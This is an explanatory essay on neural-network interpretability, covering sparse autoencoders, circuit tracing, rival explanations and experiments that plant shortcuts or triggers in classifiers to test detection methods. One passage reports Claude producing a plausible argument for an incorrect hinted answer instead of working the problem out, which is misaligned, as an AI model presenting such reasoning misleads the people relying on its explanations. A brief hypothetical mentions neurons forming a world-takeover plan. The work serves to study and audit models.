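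In this research, a feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "there is a tag". (With attributions, the word meant a part of the input.) Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which has one axis per neuron. With two neurons, the directions of two features can be perpendicular without lining up with the axes. If they lie at 45 and 135 degrees, the second neuron responds to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis.

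Superposition is a stronger hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that the directions have to overlap and no choice of axes will separate them. The smallest interesting case is three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

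The network represents a set of features by adding up their directions. It reads feature $i$ back by taking the dot product of the activations with $d_i$. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and $-\tfrac12$ with each of the others, and the $-\tfrac12$ is the interference.

| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ |
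| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If the network sets negative readings to zero, as many networks do, it reads a single feature perfectly. When two features are present, it identifies the right ones but gets their strength wrong by half. When all three are present, the activations are the same as if none were.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.7%. Training can therefore add the third feature with little loss of average accuracy. The loss is also smaller in larger networks, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 1,600 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.025 in size.

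For anyone looking for defects, the errors fall in an awkward place. They are concentrated on unusual combinations, which a held-out test rarely contains.

Polysemantic neurons are evidence for superposition but don't prove it, since the two features at 45 and 135 degrees produce them without interference. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that the network may also be using a single concept that the researcher doesn't have. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics could look at a direction that tracked entropy and see only a strange mixture of examples.

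### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular method is the sparse autoencoder, which builds on decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and statistics.

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations $x$ at one layer each time.
2. Build a small second network with far more internal units than $x$ has entries. Its first half, the encoder, turns $x$ into a long list of numbers $f = \max(0,\, W_e x + b_e)$, one for each candidate feature.
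3. Let its second half, the decoder, rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of directions, $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, each fixed at length 1.
4. Adjust all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible over the recorded activations: $$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$
5. For each feature, collect the passages where $f_i$ is largest, and have a person or a language model write a label for it.

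The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. The three directions at 120 degrees show why both terms are necessary. Their sum is zero, so the activations $(1, 0)$, which equal $d_1$, also equal $3d_1 + 2d_2 + 2d_3$ and infinitely many other combinations. The reconstruction term is the same for all of them. The sparsity term is $\lambda$ for the first and $7\lambda$ for the second, so minimizing the loss favors the first.

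The same term makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If only feature 1 is present, with a true strength of 1, the loss for a strength of $c$ is $(1-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder gives 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest features instead of penalising their size, but they still discard the smaller ones.

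A feature's label is a guess based on examples. To test it, researchers change the feature's value while the model is running. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is much stronger evidence for the label than a list of passages about bridges, though it doesn't rule out other roles for the feature.

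### What sparse autoencoders miss

The first problem is that the features don't fully reproduce the activations. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and its reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance. Models apparently use what the dictionaries leave out. Also in 2024, OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, and the altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

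The dictionary also depends on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, changing only the random seed. About 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The features that differ needn't be wrong, since two dictionaries can describe the same activations in different ways, but the difference makes it hard to maintain that a dictionary is simply the list of concepts the model uses.

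Features also split as the dictionary grows. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, each for a different kind of base64 string. This may be harmless, as the larger dictionary may just show more detail, but it leaves no obvious answer to how many features a model has.

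Absorption is a more serious problem for finding defects. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" in perpendicular directions. On the word "short", where both are true, two active features of strength 1 incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, whereas one feature that points halfway between them can represent both for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore tends to fold "starts with S" into the feature for "short". The general feature then does not activate on "short", even though its label and other examples suggest that it should. In the X-ray model, an apparently general tag detector could miss round tags because a separate "round tag" feature had absorbed them. A developer who monitored the general feature would undercount the affected patients and would not see the error in that feature's examples.

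In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether these flaws matter in practice by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. Probes limited to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. After this and other disappointing results, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten reports that feature maps also generally fail to outperform simpler methods on other tasks, such as lie detection.

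The comparison is fair for monitoring, but it favours the probe because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. A developer who doesn't suspect the metal tag can't train a probe for it, but an autoencoder's dictionary might contain a tag feature that someone notices. DeepMind's result therefore counts more against using autoencoders as detectors than against using them to search for the unexpected. Separate experiments have tested whether they help auditors find a planted fault.

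By 2026 sparse autoencoders had become one tool among several. In February, the interpretability company Goodfire retired the demonstration and programming interface it had announced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduced a variant that averages over a whole turn of conversation. Neuronpedia, a public library of model internals, lists autoencoders for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The technical problems remain. Barez and colleagues' list of current failure modes includes splitting, absorption, instability across seeds, duplicate features and features that never become active.

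### How researchers trace a circuit

To explain a model's output, researchers need to know how its features affect one another, as well as what they are. A list of features alone, even a perfect one, would be like a list of a program's variables. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) divides the work into two stages, identifying the features and then describing the circuits through which they interact.

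Its method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it is given, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so it can stand in for those neurons.

1. Replace the model's neurons with transcoder features throughout.
2. Choose one prompt, run the original model on it, and add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same output.
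3. Hold fixed the model's attention, which determines how much information passes from each word to later ones. With attention fixed, each feature's direct effect on another is just a multiplication.
4. Calculate all of these effects and draw them as a graph leading from the words of the prompt to the output, then discard the weak connections.
5. Group related features, propose an account of what they do, and test it by changing those features in the original model.

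Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". The researchers tested this account by replacing the Texas features with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", as the account predicts, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the original answer.

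Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard mathematical problem and an incorrect hint about the answer. According to Anthropic's announcement, reposted by SoylentNews as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the model sometimes produced a plausible argument for the answer in the hint instead of working the problem out. The researchers could see this in the trace, but someone who read only the written argument would have seen ordinary mathematical reasoning.

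Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the figure isn't an estimate for prompts in general. Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation, and Anthropic said that understanding one took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

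Correction terms and fixed attention make the graph tractable, but they also limit it. The correction terms ensure that the replacement model's output matches the original's, but they are as unexplained as the remainder in an autoencoder. Without them, the two models' top predictions agreed only about half the time. Because attention is fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. If the X-ray model's fault was that it always looked at the edge of the film, a graph that took its attention as given would miss the most important step.

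Researchers have since worked on some of these gaps. In July 2025, Anthropic extended the graphs to explain attention as well. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode replicated and extended circuit tracing on other models, which shows that the method isn't limited to one company's software. Each graph still describes only one prompt. Reading the weights directly would give an account that holds for all prompts, but *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* finds that superposition is an obstacle there too, because a neuron contributes to different features in different contexts.

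### When every circuit can be listed

The Dallas experiment shows that one account of the computation is good, but it doesn't rule out an equally good account that is incompatible with the first. Nobody can check for one in a large model, because there are far too many possible circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough for a computer to try nearly every possibility.

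The main example is a neural network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The aim is to find which of these the network uses, and where.

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logical step, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

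The same data can fit more than one interpretation of a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 if inputs A and B are both false, 0.5 if only one is true, and 0.9 if both are true. Someone who counts any activation above 0.3 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes "A or B", while someone who sets the threshold at 0.7 will conclude that it computes "A and B".

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out, with a stricter test called an interchange intervention. For example, a network might compute "A or B, but not both", with one neuron thought to hold the value of "A or B". When both inputs are false, the output is false. The researchers then replace that neuron's activation with the one from a run in which A was true. Under the algorithm, the output should switch to true, and the test checks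 whether the network's output does. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every such test. Each algorithm had at least one, so the network passed as an exact implementation of both.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one valid location, and none had only one circuit interpretation. These counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits and ignored interpretations that spread one logical step over several neurons.

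It is uncertain whether this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit a network that computes it, and a real task gives researchers far more data to tell them apart. The number of explanations did fall when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical functions at once, although it stopped falling significantly after four functions. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the options to one in their experiments either. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

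### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. It tested thousands of regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

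*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does the same to a language network. It runs 300 film reviews through a version of BERT, a well-known language model, with random parameters, meaning it has learned nothing. Several patterns in the activations correlate "significantly" with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. A standard statistical correction is enough to dismiss the correlations. The probe's success is more instructive. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so "excellent" and "dreadful" remain distinguishable, and the probe detects this real difference in the input rather than anything the network learned.

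The paper collects similar results for most of the methods in use. Other researchers have found apparently interpretable autoencoder features in random networks and have fitted causal accounts to those networks. These findings show that a readable list of features is poor evidence by itself. The features in Claude may still be real, since the bridge feature changed the model's behaviour in a way that matched its label.

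This part of the problem is easy to fix. Researchers can run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the real one does better. The chance of it beating all of 20 randomised copies by luck alone is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

Rival explanations of the kind that Méloux and colleagues found are harder to deal with, and more data of the same kind will not remove them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many of them to redundancy, where a network has several routes to the same output, each sufficient alone. Switching off an important component then changes nothing because another takes over, which researchers call the hydra effect. The paper recommends using more varied interventions and reporting every explanation that still fits the results, instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

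One response is that an explanation need only let people predict and control the model, so if two accounts do that equally well, it doesn't matter which is "true". Méloux and colleagues discuss this position sympathetically. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this practical outlook, but argues that a claim to be useful, like any other claim, needs a comparison with random networks and a statement of uncertainty.

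For finding defects, the practical view seems right as long as the explanations agree on what causes the failure. If 85 circuits all run from the tag to "ill", the developers know enough to ignore the differences. The differences matter when the explanations fit the available data equally well but make different predictions about new data. Suppose one circuit detects the shape of the first hospital's tags and another detects any bright patch at the edge of the film. Both predict the model's output perfectly at the first hospital, but only the second predicts the failure at a hospital with differently shaped tags. Developers trying to control the model face the same problem, because they may disable one route from the tag and leave another in place. Prediction and control are good standards only if the tests include conditions unlike those in which researchers found the explanation.

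### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but now explains the neuron differently. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face doesn't activate it.

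This is better than a label invented to cover two examples, because it makes predictions about objects outside the original puzzle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*, includes a similar case from a language model. One neuron responded to "pr", some base64 strings and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the strings and found words containing "pr".

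Cammarata believes that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things first detected one thing, then came to detect others related to it. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, the meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as related. Superposition instead predicts that unrelated features share neurons because they rarely occur together.

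In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

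Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance explains almost none of the difference. Some of it comes from the 2023 study's stricter standard, which was how well a written description predicted a neuron's activity, rather than whether the neuron has one main meaning. Mowshowitz makes the same point about comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for the newer model.

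When each neuron's positive and negative poles are counted separately, a high share of readable poles is weaker evidence against superposition than it sounds. In the example of three features in two neurons, the first neuron is positive for feature 1 and negative for features 2 and 3, while the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. If we consider one feature at a time, three of the four poles have a single meaning, even though the features are in superposition by construction.

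Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised two objections. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026), one is that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far. This objection is fair because the category allows offshoots, and whoever does the audit decides what counts as related. With enough ingenuity, people can find a theme in almost any set of pictures. Having the same auditors label neurons from both the original network and a randomised one, without knowing which was which, would show how much of the 90% comes from the network rather than the auditors.

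The other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is Nanda's worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand all of it. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so if even 2% to 4% of the poles were unexplained, there would be 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understands.

The field hasn't settled the question. In January 2026, before the essay, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) described neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread in language models, and introduced a system of AI agents to separate those meanings. On November 9, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, which outsiders can use to test Cammarata's claim. Neurons have one clear advantage over learned dictionaries: they are the model's own parts, so an analysis that includes all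 of them leaves no unexplained remainder.

### From readable neurons to readable computations

Even if Cammarata is right and every neuron has one clear job, a network's overall computation could still be unreadable, and there are concrete reasons to expect it to be hard to read.

The layers of GPT-2 XL pass information through a shared list of 1,600 numbers, to which all 307,200 neurons add their outputs. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, so the outputs of different neurons must overlap. This overlap, called superposition, can occur between layers even if each neuron responds to only one concept, and a later neuron may pick up interference from thousands of earlier ones. Researchers can't tell from the neurons' labels whether these small effects cancel out or matter, so they have to measure them.

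The other difficulty is that neurons that are easy to understand individually can be hard to understand in combination. Nanda gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The hardness results of Barceló and colleagues support the point, since they rest on networks built from neurons that act as logic gates. A neuron that computes "and" is easy to understand, so the hardness comes entirely from how the neurons combine.

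Trained networks may be much easier to understand than these worst cases, and Cammarata expects them to be. Cammarata argues that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers identify limits what its neighbours could mean. Mapping a whole network may therefore be easier than extracting one vague concept, such as deception, from neurons nobody has labelled. The strongest version of this idea is that interpretability might mostly require studying a network's own mechanisms, which Cammarata calls highly speculative.

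Even if Nanda is right, readable neurons would help developers find defects, which is a more modest goal than understanding a whole computation. If a developer had scanned the labels of the neurons with the most influence on "ill" and seen "small metal object at edge of film", they would have found the fault without suspecting the tags beforehand or understanding the rest of the network. Failing to find such a label would be much weaker evidence that the model was sound, because the fault could lie in neurons nobody has understood, in part of a neuron's behavior that its label leaves out, or in a combination of neurons that each look harmless.

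## Experiments that plant defects in classifiers and ask people to find them

Nobody has a complete list of the defects in an ordinary trained network, so nobody can tell how many an explanation method missed. Researchers therefore plant a defect by altering the training data or the parameters, confirm that the model has it, and then check whether an explanation method, or a person using one, can find it.

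Planting a fault also gives researchers a better way to judge faithfulness than erasure, the usual test, which can be misleading. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that looks for security holes in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that a popular attribution method ranked highest cut the network's confidence from 100% to about 28%, and a second method did equally well. But deleting a random 20% cut it to 12%. The remaining code probably resembled nothing in the training data, so the drop was weak evidence of which words had mattered.

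He and colleagues instead plant a trigger, a small pattern that makes the network give a chosen answer. They save copies of the network while it learns the trigger, then check whether an explanation highlights the trigger more as the network comes to depend on it. In one comparison, the correlation between highlighting and dependence was 0.98 for the plain gradient and 0.61 for LIME.

### Birds, dogs and their backgrounds

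In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues sorted defects into faults in the training data, the model and the inputs it receives after training, and planted examples of each. To create a fault in the data, they put every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, so that a network could tell the animals apart by background. The resulting network was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned this shortcut.

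Adebayo and colleagues then made heat maps with 15 attribution methods and compared each map with an ideal one that gave all the weight to the background. They used SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored less than 0.08. Against a more lenient ideal, which took into account how each method explained the background by itself, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the two worst methods became the two best. The maps evidently highlighted the background, as Adebayo and colleagues conclude, but a method's score depends a lot on the choice of ideal.

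Wrong labels were much harder to see. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, which lowered test accuracy from 94% to 88%. They then compared heat maps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This isn't surprising, because a heat map shows where the important pixels are, and a network that has memorised "bird" for a particular dog may still be using the dog's pixels. Training data attribution is a more natural tool for finding this kind of fault.

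Resetting parameters exposed a problem with some of the explanation methods. The researchers replaced the parameters of VGG-16, an image network, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced much the same maps after the upper layers were randomized. Those layers help determine which class the network chooses, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't explain the choice.

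For the last class of defect, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. With the plain gradient, the similarity was between 0.57 and 0.70, although the pixel rankings had almost no correlation. Someone who compared the maps by eye might not notice that a network had not been trained on clothing.

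The researchers also tested whether people could use the maps. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells software for identifying dog breeds. They saw photographs of four dogs at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

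One model was sound, another had been trained on completely random labels, and a third had a reset final layer. In a fourth condition, the sound model had to classify breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected all three faulty conditions. They mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason and hardly needed the heat maps.

The maps mattered more for the remaining model, which had learned a different background for each breed, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the shortcut still worked and the predictions gave little sign of the defect. The median rating was 2 with the gradient or SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over slightly noisy copies of the image) and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Some participants still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the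 sound one, with averages of 3.05 and 2.81.

For each attribution method, most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many of them did not consider this a sufficient reason to reject the model. The study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether the maps made people more suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the breeds. Most people couldn't check a diagnosis from an X-ray in the same way.

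### When nobody mentions the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated whether explanations such as heat maps help users find a planted defect when they don't know what to look for. They planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to assign the patient to one of five age groups, they put the tag on every image from the pre-puberty group.

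To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images from the other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of its predictions then switched to the shortcut's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the shortcuts.

The table gives some of the SSIM scores for the tag in hand X-rays. The ideal map puts all the weight on the tag.

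| What the researchers compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged X-ray, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight a visible tag when the model relies on it, but the second shows that they highlight it only somewhat less when the model ignores it. A developer who saw a bright tag on a heat map could therefore easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. When the model relied on a blurred background instead, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps barely revealed the shortcut even to someone who knew about it.

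The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only X-rays without one. If the two models' maps look alike, nothing in them would alert the user. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test. But by their rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ for three of the four methods. The difference might still be useless, since a user with one model has nothing to compare it with, and the maps of two sound models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much.

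The scenario is also too pessimistic for common shortcuts. If a fifth of the X-rays had tags, a developer who looked at the maps of ten random X-rays would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one with a tag. The scenario is more realistic for a shortcut that appears in one image in a thousand.

The concept method measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Testing only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, gave no sign that anything was wrong. One proposed remedy is to segment the images automatically and treat the segments as candidate concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

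They also tested a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. A common score for such a ranking is the number of top images in the same class as the test image. That score improved when the model was faulty. A user might be reassured that the model based its prediction for a pre-puberty hand on other pre-puberty hands, when in fact the tag linked the images.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

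The 2022 study also improved on the earlier user experiment. It had 200 participants, including a group who saw only the model's predictions, and the researchers told some randomly chosen participants about possible shortcuts. Participants again rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 to 5. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
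|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants rejected the faulty model only when they had concept scores and knew about the shortcut. Heat maps did not lead participants to reject it, even when they knew about the shortcut.

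The table supports explanations slightly more than this summary suggests. Participants who knew nothing about shortcuts gave the faulty model a 3 if they had any of the three kinds of explanation and a 4 if they had none, and the paper marks all three differences as statistically significant. Those with heat maps or concept scores also rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while those with only the predictions did not. The influential training images seem only to have made people more cautious, since participants who saw them gave both models a 3.

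However, one-point differences between medians on a five-point scale are weak evidence. Participants who knew about shortcuts but saw only the predictions preferred the faulty model, with a median rating of 4 to 3, for no obvious reason. The participants also varied in expertise. Of the 200, 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 said they had no familiarity with the subject.

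### Are the scores or the explanations at fault?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measures behind these results. They made artificial heat maps for simple shapes, some ideal and some pure noise. On the measure for known shortcuts, the ideal maps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97, which on its own would suggest an excellent explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images score almost zero, so SSIM apparently depends heavily on the kind of image and noise. The scores also have different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't show whether a heat map does better than a list of training images.

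Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each sort, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model was faulty.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the explanation method's score.

A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing. Noise scored 0.51 and the ideal heat maps 0.82. Even ideal maps can't reach 1, because an image that has neither the shortcut nor the class associated with it gets the same explanation from both models.

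Cardozo and colleagues found that the explanations real methods produce often contain substantial information about whether a model relies on a shortcut, though frequently in a form that people can't perceive. This is compatible with the failure of Adebayo's participants. The finding doesn't give developers a way to detect unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound. To build such a collection for the hospital tag, developers would have to know about the tag. The result still suggests that better ways of displaying or processing explanations could help, at least for simple shapes like those in these experiments.

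Another possibility is that Adebayo and colleagues tested the wrong methods. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanting obstruction in chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. They varied the share of these patients' X-rays with the artefact from 0% to 100%. The test X-rays had the same artefacts in the same proportions, so the models' test accuracy rose with that share and was almost perfect at 100%.

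They compared five post hoc methods, applied to an ordinary network, with Attri-Net, a network designed for interpretability. For each X-ray where adding the artefact changed the diagnosis, they measured the share of the artefact's pixels that fell within the 10% of pixels the explanation ranked highest. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had difficulty with the lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a patch can easily cover a small tag. Only Attri-Net's maps showed the lines in a way people could interpret.

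SHAP's success is consistent with its poor results on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, because removing a whole tag is much closer to the comparison SHAP makes than slightly changing one pixel is.

Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for known tags in the 2022 study but did poorly in this one. Sun and colleagues found that it highlighted the artefact about equally whether or not the model relied on it, and the 2022 study found that it was especially prone to false alarms. These results are consistent, because a method that highlights any conspicuous object will score well in a test where the model always relies on that object.

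Attri-Net's result is encouraging for inherently interpretable models, but it comes from one model on one task. The model is also only partly interpretable in the strict sense. A neural network generates a map for each disease, and a simple weighted sum turns the map into a diagnosis. A person can follow the sum but not how the network produced the map. No people took part in the experiment, though Sun and colleagues call experiments with people the ultimate test. Their measure requires knowing where the artefact is, so it tests whether the evidence is in the map but not whether a radiologist would notice it.

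### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow, and a person may forget earlier ones. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups the heat maps of many images by similarity. In the X-ray example, the maps that highlight the tag should form their own group, and a developer would have to review only a few groups instead of a thousand maps.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested how well this works under difficult conditions. Delzer and Bender planted very strong shortcuts in small image datasets, leaving hardly any images in which the shortcut and the class did not match, such as an image of a healthy patient with a tag. They then tried several methods of correcting the model. Most of these methods require knowing which training images have the shortcut, so they ran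 those methods twice, once with the true groups and once with groups found by SpRAy.

SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. The imbalance also made it hard to choose between versions of a model. Developers make that choice using a validation set, another batch of held-out examples, and if almost no healthy patient in it has a tag, they can't reliably tell which version has stopped using the tag. Correction methods based on explanations generally outperformed the others, and the most consistent method adds altered copies of images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the class.

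Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, apply a similar idea to sound. Their method takes explanations that mark which moments of a recording mattered to the model's prediction, finds concepts that recur across recordings, and presents them to people for review. On data with planted correlations, it reliably uncovered shortcuts such as a model using laughter to predict applause. Reviewers don't have to think of laughter in advance, whereas the need to guess concepts beforehand was the main weakness of the concept method in the 2022 study. Laughter is easy to recognise once it is on the list, but a slight hum from one brand of microphone might not be.

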